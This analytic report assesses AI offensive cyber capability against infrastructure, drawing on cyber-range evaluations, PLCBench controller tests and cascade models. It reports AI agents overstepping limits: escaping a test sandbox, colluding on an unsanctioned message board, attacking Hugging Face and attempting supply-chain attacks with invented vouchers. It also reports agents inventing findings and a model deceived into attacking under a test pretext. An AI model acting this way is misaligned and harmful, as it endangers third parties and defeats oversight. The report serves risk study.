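AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April the model got stuck on the ordinary IT part of Cooling Tower, an industrial range. Its failure is therefore weak evidence of how it would have handled the industrial part. A later version from the same model's training finished the range by May. Operators who reassess the risk only when a new product launches could miss such an improvement.

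### What three successes in ten mean

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often a model succeeds. For three successes in ten, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 percent. The improvement on the corporate range, from three successes to six, is also uncertain. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large in more than a third of such comparisons.

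This uncertainty matters less to an attacker who can keep trying. Ten independent attempts give about a 52 percent chance of at least one success if each succeeds 7 percent of the time, and about a 97 percent chance if each succeeds 30 percent of the time. However, someone at a real plant might notice the failed attempts, which nobody was there to do on the cyber range.

The confidence interval also accounts only for chance variation between the ten attempts, which all took place on the same simulated plant. The model might always fail or always succeed at another plant. To estimate its success rate against industrial networks in general, AISI would need to test it on many different ones.

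Both ranges were easier than a well-defended network because the model already had access, there were no defenders or defensive tools, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The lack of a penalty matters because AI attacks have tended to be conspicuous. In March 2026 the NCSC judged that the models of the time were noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*, an article by two University of Surrey academics (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

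These simplifications are closer to reality in this scenario than they would be for a bank. An attacker who has broken into the pump contractor already has access to its customers, and a small water utility may have nobody watching its network at night.

### A harder network and the newest models

AISI then built "Zero Energy", a range meant to stay difficult for some time. It simulates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research and, despite its name, has no power equipment. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI had deliberately left a route for the model to find in the earlier ranges, but it left none in this one.

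AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), released on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which is much firmer evidence than three successes in ten. The 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate is about 74 to 100 percent. The costs also support the argument that AI removes a shortage of labour. If sixty utilities had networks of this difficulty, one run against each would cost about $10,000 in total, and all sixty could run at the same time.

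Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's finding that both Astra models got in by forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. This is some evidence against the amplification view, which holds that AI mainly speeds up attacks on familiar weaknesses.

The result has important limits. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter ones. A setup mistake gave the models more internal access than AISI had intended, so they effectively started with a foothold in the network, though without login details. AISI plans to test entry from outside and movement from inside separately in the next version. The network was also smaller than most corporate ones and had no real users. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a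 ceiling" because it thinks the models can probably do more than this range required.

AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models. It intends to test other companies' models, but for now there is no like-for-like comparison with Google's Gemini 4 or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

The security company Irregular found a similar jump between OpenAI's models in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The average success rate on complete attack scenarios rose from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 percent for GPT-6 Astra. But on a separate set of challenges involving real software and hardware, neither model solved any in the hardest category.

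### Tests with defences switched on

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team. Thesis9 points out that Zero Energy therefore could not show whether a model can avoid detection, keep its access or cause damage on a live network.

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, is the closest published test. It uses eight simulated company networks with 156 internal computers. Some contain security software or honeypots, which are decoy machines that reveal an intruder who touches them. The best of six AI systems, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex coding tool, completed 31.7 percent of the tasks that follow a first break-in, and 46.3 percent when given more specific hints.

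The systems sometimes changed their attacks to get past the security software. But they also touched honeypots, left warning signs, failed at long chains of steps and gave different results when Liu and colleagues repeated the test. GPT-5.5 is several versions older than the models that solved Zero Energy, so its success rates are probably out of date. The newer models may be better at breaking in without being better at avoiding detection.

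How long an attacker must stay hidden depends on the attack. An attacker who wants to strike immediately could need only a day or two, but one who wants sixty towns to lose water during a particular heatwave has to get in beforehand and remain unnoticed until then. No cyber range tests whether a model could stay in a network for years, as Volt Typhoon did.

### Attacks in which people chose the targets

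In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, which it disclosed that November and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It was the first publicly known case of AI carrying out most of a large intrusion campaign. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the group built software around Anthropic's coding agent and deceived the model by presenting the attack as a test of defences. The agent explored networks, found and used weaknesses, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. The 80 to 90 percent figure quoted earlier is Anthropic's estimate of how much of the tactical work the agent did.

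People still ran the campaign. They built the software that directed the agent, chose about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government as targets, and made the decisions at a few important points. They also had to check the agent's results, because it exaggerated some findings and invented others. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. By the distinction made at the start of this report, the AI did more than assist but did not act on its own.

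The campaign had a far lower success rate than the newest models have on Zero Energy. It used a model more than a year older and targeted real organisations, so the difference does not show how much real defences lowered the rate.

Attackers have since adopted similar methods more widely. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to the journalist Alexander Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Two months earlier, Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) had noted that no large rise in attacks had followed the summer's advances in AI. The NCSC says that many attackers combine software made for authorised security testing with cheap open models, and that none of the weaknesses they exploit are new.

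The FBI followed with its own warning on 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which describes "largely automated" attacks since at least October on organisations around the world in several critical infrastructure sectors. The title uses "super intelligence" because a Trump administration executive order directs the agency to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). The term does not mean that the attackers have an AI with superhuman abilities.

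People direct these attacks too. Reyes (2026) reports in *FBI warns autonomous AI frameworks target government* that humans still pick the targets. Monitum OT's *FBI warns attackers use autonomous AI against infrastructure and government* (2026) describes tools that automate the steps of an attack under human direction.

The FBI describes intrusions that begin with exploring a network and end with stealing data, rather than stopping equipment. Stolen maintenance records could still help an attacker exploit hidden dependencies, and the FBI specifically urges organisations to protect their partner and supplier systems. Its warning shows that attackers use AI agents against infrastructure organisations, but it does not name the victims, count the attacks or indicate how often they succeed. Skinner reports that CISA has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, which is no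 more precise.

A week after reporting that attackers were using familiar weaknesses, the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The two statements are compatible because the earlier one described the tools attackers were using that autumn, while the later one was about the best models, tested without their safeguards. How long attackers' tools lag behind those models depends largely on when similar models become available without effective safeguards.

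### How far behind open-weight models are

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Its developer cannot monitor its use, ban a user or withdraw it, and users can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. An attacker with such a model would not have to disguise harmful requests or get past a company's filters.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that leading open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On the corporate range, it matched one released almost seven months earlier, but AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. Epoch AI, a research group, reached an estimate near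 the top of AISI's span in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October 2026.

Another Chinese model, Kimi K3, soon finished the corporate range once in ten attempts, according to a joint British and American assessment from July that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. The strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

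If the lag stays between four and seven months, an open-weight model could match GPT-6 Astra, which dates from September 2026, between January and April 2027. This is an extrapolation, and AISI warns that its July results do not predict whether open models will repeat the largest recent jumps. Even if they do, an attacker will need the computing power to run them. But a criminal group does not need the best model to enter a poorly protected utility.

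Open models can also make repeated attempts cheaper. AISI estimated that a full run on the corporate range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek about seventy times for the price of one Opus run. But DeepSeek did not get as far through the range, and repeated attempts achieve little if the model gets stuck at the same step each time.

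### Acting without instructions

The range results measure ability, and a very capable model may have little inclination to attack without being told to. Evidence on inclination comes from tests in which agents went beyond their assigned tasks.

The most serious known case was in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's staff had set the agents a hacking test and reduced their safeguards, but had not told them to attack Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. *GPT-6 Astra*, an article by the Italian technology company noze, summarises METR's account as agents with an impossible task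 looking for a way out and ending up working together.

Woodward and Rogoyski object to describing these agents as having "gone rogue". They argue that the agents pursued the goal they had been given, and that people had failed to enforce any limits on their methods. This is a reasonable account of who was responsible, but an agent that breaks into a supplier to finish its work could do as much harm to infrastructure as one whose goal is to cause damage.

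AISI had a similar incident that same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber test, using seven models with internet access and some safeguards switched off. In 10 runs, agents took actions against real people or organisations that nobody had requested:

| Model | Runs | Runs with such actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

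In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, since anyone who used the project could have received the code. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The table's figure for Mythos 5, 9 of 43 (about 21 percent), is not a reliable rate. Some agents found and reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not independent. Errors in the instructions also led some agents to believe they could not solve the task within its limits, but others behaved this way with correct instructions. AISI could not establish when the agents understood they were dealing with real people.

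AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations where no action could reach the outside world. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model carried out these attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the model attempted such attacks in 60 of 499 simulations when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited it.

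OpenAI's own test suggests the opposite. OpenAI built it after the Hugging Face break-in to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Both AISI's and OpenAI's results can be right because they tested different situations. A model may have learned to avoid one kind of overreach but not another, so a good score on one test is weak evidence about its behaviour in other situations.

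These agents were trying to pass tests, not to cut off a public service. Most of the tests were about hacking, which may have made an attack seem like an acceptable method. The nearest equivalent for the pump contractor would be an agent that uses a customer's login without permission because it can't otherwise clear a backlog of repairs. Clear instructions would probably make this rare. But if the 0.4 percent rate from AISI's simulations applied to such work, a contractor that gave its agents 10,000 jobs a year would still have about 40 cases.

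## Can access be turned into physical damage?

Intruders have wrecked real machinery through its controls, though people, not AI, seem to have carried out those attacks. In laboratory tests, AI agents have pushed simulated plants into unsafe states and held them there. Nobody has publicly shown an AI damaging a working plant with separate safety equipment and staff on duty.

### Between a command and a broken machine

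An industrial controller rereads its sensors and sends new commands many times a second. An intruder who reaches the controller can often change some of the values it uses, but many such changes do no harm. The value may be unrelated to the machinery, or the controller may overwrite it in the next cycle. The process may also drift briefly and then recover, because the controller is designed to correct drift.

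To do damage, the intruder has to know which change matters at that site and then hold the process in an unsafe state long enough for, for example, a motor to overheat or a tank to drain. In that time, separate safety equipment may shut the process down, or staff may step in. Kaspersky ICS CERT reports that hackers attacked the control systems of a thermal power plant in Sweden in spring 2025 but failed. The country's minister for civil defence said the plant's built-in protection had stopped them.

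Stored supplies also give defenders time. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* reports that staff in Braham, Minnesota, restarted the plant in 90 minutes after the July 2026 attack stopped the pump, and that the water tower usually holds a two-day supply. The attackers would have had to keep the plant stopped for about thirty times as long to leave residents without water.

If the attackers had ruined the pump's motor, they would not have needed to stay in the network, because the outage would have lasted until someone replaced the motor. Damage therefore matters a great deal in this scenario, where a new motor can take months to arrive.

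An intruder who only wants to interrupt service can even use safety equipment to do it. Kaspersky ICS CERT reports that in April 2026 a student in Taiwan stopped four high-speed trains for 48 minutes by sending a false emergency alarm over the railway's radio system. The brakes worked as designed, so the trains stopped without damage.

### Simulated plants with real controllers

In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how often AI agents can turn access to a controller into a lasting physical effect. They connected four real commercial controllers, each from a different manufacturer and running its normal software, to computer simulations of four processes. The processes ranged in complexity from a single tank to four linked tanks.

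Each agent started with a network connection to a controller, a description of the process, a harmful goal and a limited view of how the process was behaving. It was not told how to communicate with the controller, what program the controller was running or which stored values affected which equipment. It had an hour and 100 actions to find out. To succeed, it had to hold the process in the harmful state for 30 consecutive seconds.

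Zhou and colleagues scored each run from their own recordings of the network traffic and the process, because an agent's account of its progress may be wrong. Before testing any agent, they also checked that each simulated plant stayed stable when left alone, and that a script with full knowledge of the plant could reach the harmful goal.

Five AI models made three attempts at each of the 16 combinations of controller and process, which gave 240 runs. Of these, 75 succeeded, or 31.3 percent. The others failed at different points:

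| How the run ended | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent never found the service through which the controller communicates | 49 |
| It found the service but never got a valid reading | 49 |
| It got a reading but changed nothing that could affect the process | 5 |
| It made a relevant change but caused no lasting disturbance | 22 |
| It disturbed the process but did not sustain the goal | 40 |
| It succeeded | 75 |

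In the 98 runs that ended before a valid reading, agents failed at a computing problem, and 96 of those runs involved two of the four controllers. On the other two, agents got readings in 118 of 120 runs. Zhou and colleagues then ran the same processes on software controllers that all communicated in one common way. Agents made a relevant change in all 60 of those runs and succeeded in half. An unusual controller can therefore delay an agent, but it is no longer an obstacle once the attacker has a suitable tool.

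The 62 runs in which agents made a relevant change but did not sustain the goal better reflect the engineering problem. The share of such runs depended on how complicated the process was. Once agents had made a relevant change, they succeeded in 25 of 34 runs on the single tank but only 11 of 33 on the four linked tanks, where they had to raise the level in one tank while keeping another within limits. Most real plants have many more connected parts than the four-tank process.

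Success rates differed widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, while the other four models together succeeded in 37 of 192. Among runs in which the model made a relevant change, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of 40 and the others in 37 of 97. So understanding these small processes was hardly an obstacle for the strongest model in the test. GPT-5.5 was not fully reliable, since it succeeded on all three attempts in only 9 of the 16 combinations, but it is now several versions old.

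### What live plant data is worth to an attacker

Zhou and colleagues also repeated 90 of the runs, this time letting the agents see intermediate physical readings, the state of the control loops and short summaries of recent behaviour. These runs left out the single tank and used only the two controllers that agents had found easy to read. Among runs in which agents made a relevant change, the success rate rose from 44.2 percent (38 of 86) to 64.0 percent (57 of 89).

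This is likely because an agent with more readings can see sooner whether a change is working or another part of the control system is counteracting it. The extra data would then help at the stage where attackers should fail, according to the engineering-knowledge view. An attacker who doesn't understand a plant in advance could partly compensate by watching how it responds.

Zhou and colleagues are right to call the rise only an association. Each percentage excludes runs that never made a relevant change, so the two figures cover slightly different sets of runs. The fuller view added several kinds of information at once, so the test cannot show which helped. Some of the rise may also be luck, because a model can act differently each time it attempts the same task.

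Counting all 90 runs avoids the first of these problems, and successes then rose from 38 to 57. If the runs were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. They were not fully independent, because the same five models faced the same six setups three times each. The extra data probably helped, but a test on two controllers gives only a rough idea of how much.

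The agents received live readings, not the drawings and work orders in a contractor's files. A drawing can show which pipe a valve controls, but not how the process is responding at that moment. The result therefore applies most directly to remote monitoring. Even if a contractor's connection can only read a pump's temperature, an intruder who controls the pump by another route could use those readings as a guide.

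Nobody has tested whether stolen maintenance records give a similar advantage. They could plausibly help an agent at an earlier stage, when it is choosing which changes to try.

### Adapting an attack to a second controller

In September 2026, the security company Forescout ran a test on the controller itself, with no industrial process involved. Forescout already had a way to run its own code on one model of controller. A researcher and Anthropic's Claude adapted that method to a similar model from the same manufacturer. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in AI usage fees.

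Claude needed a lot of help from the researcher, who steered it away from dead ends, corrected false leads and supplied technical details that it could not work out. Daniel dos Santos, Forescout's vice-president of research, told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI needed help focusing on what to exploit and how. Forescout concedes that the same researcher could arguably have done the job alone, faster and for less money. For an expert, then, using Claude may have been no help or even a hindrance. A novice could not have given Claude the same help, so the test does not show that AI lets novices carry out such attacks.

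Forescout's test covered one device. It used a model from early 2026, so its finding about how much help Claude needed is probably out of date. Later targets could also take less effort, because once Claude had solved the main problem, it produced two working versions of the attack in 12 minutes.

The researcher then asked Claude to extend the attack, and one of its attempts permanently destroyed the controller. An attacker trying to control a plant secretly would have lost that control and probably alerted the staff, but destroying the controller might be enough for someone who wanted disruption. Suppose all sixty of the contractor's utilities used the same controller and the contractor kept five spares. If an attacker destroyed every controller, 55 utilities would have to run their pumps by hand until more arrived. The attacker wouldn't need to know anything about pumps, but the attack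 would have to work at every site, and the harm would depend on how long each town could manage by hand.

Forescout sees a more immediate risk in an authorised agent taking a wrong action on physical equipment than in an agent deciding to attack a controller. If a maintenance contractor lets an AI agent update its customers' controllers, the agent could destroy some of the controllers by mistake.

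### The food plant and the water malware

People usually cite two cases mentioned earlier from Kaspersky ICS CERT's August review as evidence that engineering knowledge is what attackers lack: the wrecked compressors at an Israeli food plant and the failed malware for water plants.

At the food plant, the intruder treated the two refrigeration systems differently, which allows an unusually direct comparison. Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant* reports the findings of Profero, the security firm that investigated. On the older system, the intruder changed only settings and alarm limits, and engineers restored it the same night. On the newer one, the intruder also erased the controller's configuration and ran the equipment in a way that destroyed three compressors. Engineers had to trace every wire in the electrical panel to rebuild the configuration. Kaspersky ICS CERT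 adds that the replacement compressors did not match the originals, so the engineers had to redo much of the system, which took most of a week.

The attack required what Cooling Post calls "an understanding of thermodynamics", but no malware on the controllers. The relief valves opened as designed but did not save the compressors. Safety devices protect against the dangers their designers had in mind, and an intruder who understands the process may find another.

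The water malware, ZionSiphon, is weaker evidence. It was meant to raise chlorine levels and water pressure at Israeli plants. The coding error that made it delete itself was in its check for whether it was running in Israel, and had nothing to do with water treatment. The code for communicating with industrial equipment was also unfinished, and Help Net Security reports that only the component that spread the malware on USB drives worked. Kaspersky ICS CERT blames careless and immature developers and says the malware was still early in development, so it may have been a leaked draft. Either way, much of what it lacked was competent programming, which AI can now readily provide.

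A larger attack in October 2026 is harder to reconcile with the claim that engineering knowledge is scarce. The journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reported in *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* that attackers remotely triggered the defrost function of supermarket refrigerators, spoiling fresh food. The group that owns the Intermarché chain said the equipment's supplier managed the affected systems, but it is not known whether the attackers got in through the supplier.

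French authorities later put the number of stores at about 700 and linked at least 15 fires to the attack, according to *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026). They attributed the attack to a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *Iranian hackers turned up the heat on French supermarket freezers, says France* (Cluley, 2026) puts the damage at tens of millions of euros. *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (DomainTools Investigations, 2026) reports that a second wave hit retailers in several other European countries in November, and that someone also tampered with cold storage at three French blood service sites.

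The attackers needed little knowledge of refrigeration to spoil the food, because the manufacturer had built the necessary engineering into a single function. The food was also perishable, so they only had to keep it warm for hours. Access can therefore be enough to cause physical damage when the process is simple and the goods are fragile. It is unclear whether the attackers intended the fires.

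The same hackers also targeted several small hydroelectric plants in France, where officials described the disruption as moderate. The hackers may have known less about turbines than about refrigeration, or the plants may have been better protected. Kaspersky ICS CERT's review and Cooling Post do not mention AI in connection with the food plant, and neither does Martin's October report on the supermarkets. Evidently, people can find the knowledge they need for some targets without AI.

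The December 2025 attack on the smaller Polish heat and power plant shows that a prepared intruder can still fail to interrupt service to customers. According to CERT Polska, the intruder spent about a week exploring the plant's network before the attack. The attack stopped a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system. Staff began recovery while the intruder was still in the network, and they reloaded the controllers from backups. No customers lost heat or electricity.

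The intruder may not have known how to break the turbine or may not have wanted to, so it is unclear which barrier mattered. The case shows how maintenance work can hide an attack. Contractors were working at the plant that day, and its managers first assumed that one of the contractors' engineers had made a mistake.

### How much of the knowledge AI now supplies

AI now has much of the general engineering knowledge that attackers used to lack. GPT-5.5 could hardly have succeeded in 38 of 40 runs without some understanding of tanks, heaters and feedback. The earlier results from AISI's "Cooling Tower" and from the industrial test laboratory support this. The August 2026 advisory shows that attackers have also started to use AI on industrial controllers.

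Knowledge of a particular site is harder to get, and the agents in PLCBench got it by trial and error. In its successful runs, GPT-5.5 typically needed 38 actions. Some only read data, but others changed how the process ran. At a working pumping station, a wrong guess might set off an alarm or stop the pump, giving staff a reason to investigate. Good maintenance records could reduce the number of guesses, so stolen records may be more useful to an AI that already has the general knowledge than to an attacker who lacks it.

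The simulated plants were also easier targets than many real ones. Their protection depended on control logic that did not prevent some harmful states. A separate safety device, with its own sensors and no network connection, could prevent some of those states, and the agent could not have altered it. Zhou and colleagues did not test damage to equipment, effects across a whole plant or how operators would respond. Thirty seconds in an abnormal state may do no lasting harm to a real machine.

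The models' training data probably also covered the processes, since four linked tanks are a standard exercise in control engineering. A forty-year-old pumping station, however, may have unrecorded repairs that no textbook describes.

A better test would use a physical plant that its builders had never described in public. The plant would have separate safety devices, and its operators would not know when an attack was coming. If AI agents regularly caused faults that took days to repair, and skilled hackers with no engineering training did not, then AI would be supplying the engineering knowledge the hackers lacked. Repeating the test with and without the plant's maintenance records would show how much those records help an attacker.

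If the newest models mostly tripped the safety devices or alerted the operators, the engineering-knowledge view would still hold, but more because of these protections than because the knowledge is scarce. A real attack could also change the answer if investigators recovered logs showing that an AI, rather than the person directing it, had worked out how to break the machine.

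## Would a failure spread or stay local?

Spare capacity, stored supplies and the ability to cut off a damaged part keep most infrastructure failures local. Failures that reach many places either cascade from one part to the next or have a common cause, such as a problem at a shared supplier. No publicly known cyberattack has set off a cascading blackout, but attacks on shared suppliers have disrupted thousands of organisations at once.

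### The arithmetic of a shared supplier

Suppose 100 operators each have a 1 percent chance of failing in any year. Their failures could be independent, or all 100 could depend on a single supplier that has a 1 percent chance of failing and stops all of them when it does.

| | Independent operators | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures a year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year with no failure | 37% | 99% |
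| Chance that ten or more fail in the same year | About 1 in 13 million | 1% |
| Chance of thirty years with no failure | Practically none | 74% |

The average number of failures is the same, but in most years the shared supplier looks safer. Over thirty years, an inspector would probably see no failures among the 100 operators that share a supplier. If the operators were independent, the inspector would see about thirty separate failures, and repair firms would have had a chance to practise on each one.

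Even a small shared risk makes widespread failure much more likely. If only a tenth of each operator's risk came from the shared supplier, the chance of all 100 failing together would be 0.1 percent a year. That is still about 13,000 times the chance of ten or more failing in the same year if their failures were independent.

A supplier's failure doesn't necessarily stop every customer, as SolarWinds showed. If each customer had a 20 percent chance of failing when the supplier did, about twenty would fail on average, and the yearly chance of ten or more customers failing would still be close to 1 percent.

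Sites that fail at the same time also have to wait for the same repair crews. Suppose there are five crews and each can repair one site a day. A hundred failures spread over a century would cause about 100 site-days of lost service, but a hundred on the same morning would take twenty days to repair and cause 1,050.

### How two networks can bring each other down

A cascade depends on how one failure affects the next part of the system. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009), which Nature published in 2010, proposed the best-known model of this. The model has two networks of equal size, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Random links join the nodes within each network, and each power station is paired with one computer. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the largest connected cluster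 in its own network.

The cascade then runs as follows:

1. Some power stations fail at random, and the computers that depend on them stop.
2. The loss splits the power network into clusters. Stations outside the largest cluster stop, and so do their computers.
3. The computer network has different links, so it breaks in different places. Computers outside its largest cluster stop, and so do their power stations.
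4. This splits the power network further, and the damage passes back and forth until no more nodes fail or none are left.

Let k be the average number of links per node, p the share of nodes that survive the first failure, and P the share still working at the end. For a single network on its own:

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))

For the two interdependent networks:

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

The expression in brackets is the chance that a surviving node is connected to the main cluster. It is squared in the second equation because a node must be connected in both networks. When P is small, the squared term shrinks much faster than P, so a small working cluster cannot sustain itself. In a single network, the working share shrinks gradually to zero as p falls towards 1/k, whereas in the pair it drops abruptly from about 1.2564/k to zero when p falls to about 2.4554/k.

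With an average of four links per node, the thresholds are about 61 percent for the pair and 25 percent for the single network. Solving the equations for k = 4 gives these results:

| Nodes that survive the first failure | Still working at the end: single network | Still working at the end: interdependent pair |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 60% | 53% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |

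Between the second and third rows, two percentage points of extra damage turn a badly damaged system into one that fails completely. The collapse also takes a while to show. If 60 percent of nodes survive the first failure, the working share falls to 53, 43, 39 and 36 percent in the first four stages. The system appears to be stabilizing, but the working share reaches zero at the fifteenth stage.

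If real infrastructure behaved like this, an attacker would not need to destroy much, and operators could pass the point of no return without noticing. Later researchers have disputed several of the assumptions behind the result.

### Objections to the model

Complete dependence is the easiest assumption to reject. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, point out that in practice some nodes of a power network can work without the communication network, and some communication nodes can work without the power network. When the coupling is weak enough, the networks decline gradually instead of collapsing abruptly. In one case they solved, where every node in the second network depends on the first, the decline is gradual if less than about 21 percent of the first network's nodes depend on the second. A generator that can run without instructions therefore protects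 other customers as well as its own.

*The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) models each network as a grid in which nodes connect only to their neighbours, which is closer to how pipes and power lines run than random links are. Any coupling between two such grids makes the collapse abrupt. A single grid breaks up when about 59 percent of its nodes survive, and two fully coupled grids break up when about 83 percent do. Weak coupling is therefore reassuring only if real networks have enough long-distance links.

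A more fundamental objection, from physics, is that failures in a power grid don't only spread between directly linked nodes, as they do in the model. When a power line fails, its load shifts to every parallel route at once, and the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away. *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack, 2010) compared measures based only on a network's connections with a simulation of power flows, using 40 areas of the eastern North American grid and a standard test network. The two showed similar trends on average but agreed poorly about individual failures. Many disturbances that barely affected the connections caused very large blackouts in the simulation, so the simple measures can also make a grid look safer than it is.

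Coupling can also do some good, which the original model leaves out. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, simulated a version of the Polish power grid with 2,383 nodes, joined to a communication network that lets operators see an overload and reduce demand before more lines fail. They tried three kinds of coupling:

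| What happens when one side fails | Effect of adding more connections |
|---|---|
| Communication equipment has reliable batteries and keeps working | The grid becomes more robust |
| Communication equipment may fail, depending on how bad the local power cut is | The grid becomes more robust, but by less |
| Generators and customers lose power as soon as their communication link fails | The grid becomes more fragile |

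Only the last resembles the model of Buldyrev and colleagues, and Korkali and colleagues consider it far from normal engineering practice. Control equipment almost always has batteries, and a power station that loses contact with its control centre usually keeps running. In the Italian blackout of September 2003, communication failures prolonged the blackout by slowing restoration, which is different from spreading it to a wider area.

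Links between similar networks are less clearly beneficial. According to *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011), a few connections to a neighbouring grid reduce a network's largest cascades, because the neighbour can absorb excess load. With too many connections, overloads spread more easily from neighbouring grids, and the largest cascades across the whole system grow.

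Together, these objections make the sudden collapse of two well-designed networks unlikely, but they don't rule out such a collapse where backup is poor. The most useful question about a particular dependency is whether a machine carries on, slows down or stops when it loses the other network.

### Six large disruptions

Six well-documented events allow a rough test of these ideas:

| Event | Attack? | Cause | Spread | Duration | What stopped or limited it |
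|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North American blackout, August 2003 | No | Power lines touched trees while failed alarm software left operators unaware | About 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario | Up to four days, with rolling cuts in Ontario for longer | The disturbance weakened with distance, and automatic switches separated the affected area |
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Yes | Ransomware on business computers led the company to shut its fuel lines | Fuel shortages in the south-eastern United States | About six days, and longer at some filling stations | The company restarted the lines |
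| Change Healthcare, February 2024 | Yes | Ransomware at a firm that processes medical claims and payments | Hospitals, doctors and pharmacies across the United States | Weeks, and months for some services | Other processors, paper claims and advance payments |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | No | A faulty update to security software | About 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide | Hours to about ten days | CrowdStrike withdrew the update, and staff repaired computers by hand |
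| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | No | High voltage made generators disconnect one after another | Mainland Spain and Portugal, and briefly a small part of France | Less than a day | The lines to France and Morocco disconnected |
| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | Yes | Attackers destroyed control equipment and data | At least 30 wind and solar farms and two heat and power plants | A short outage at one plant | Generators ran without remote control; security software and staff stopped the rest |

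The events in the table are famous cases, so they cannot show how often failures spread. For each one, there were many broken pumps and infected computers that nobody outside the organisation heard about.

The two large blackouts are the clearest examples of cascading failure, and neither was an attack. The joint US-Canadian task force found no sign of malicious action in the 2003 blackout. Over about half an hour, three high-voltage lines in Ohio touched trees and failed, and the power they had carried shifted to other lines and overloaded them. The main cascade lasted about seven minutes.

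The Iberian cascade was faster still. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the association of European grid operators, describes three groups of generators, totaling about 2,000 megawatts, disconnecting within twenty seconds. Generators help hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, so each loss pushed the voltage higher and caused more disconnections. Within four seconds after the third group disconnected, Spain's alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too. Automatic systems cut off customers, the standard remedy for too little generation, but this could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

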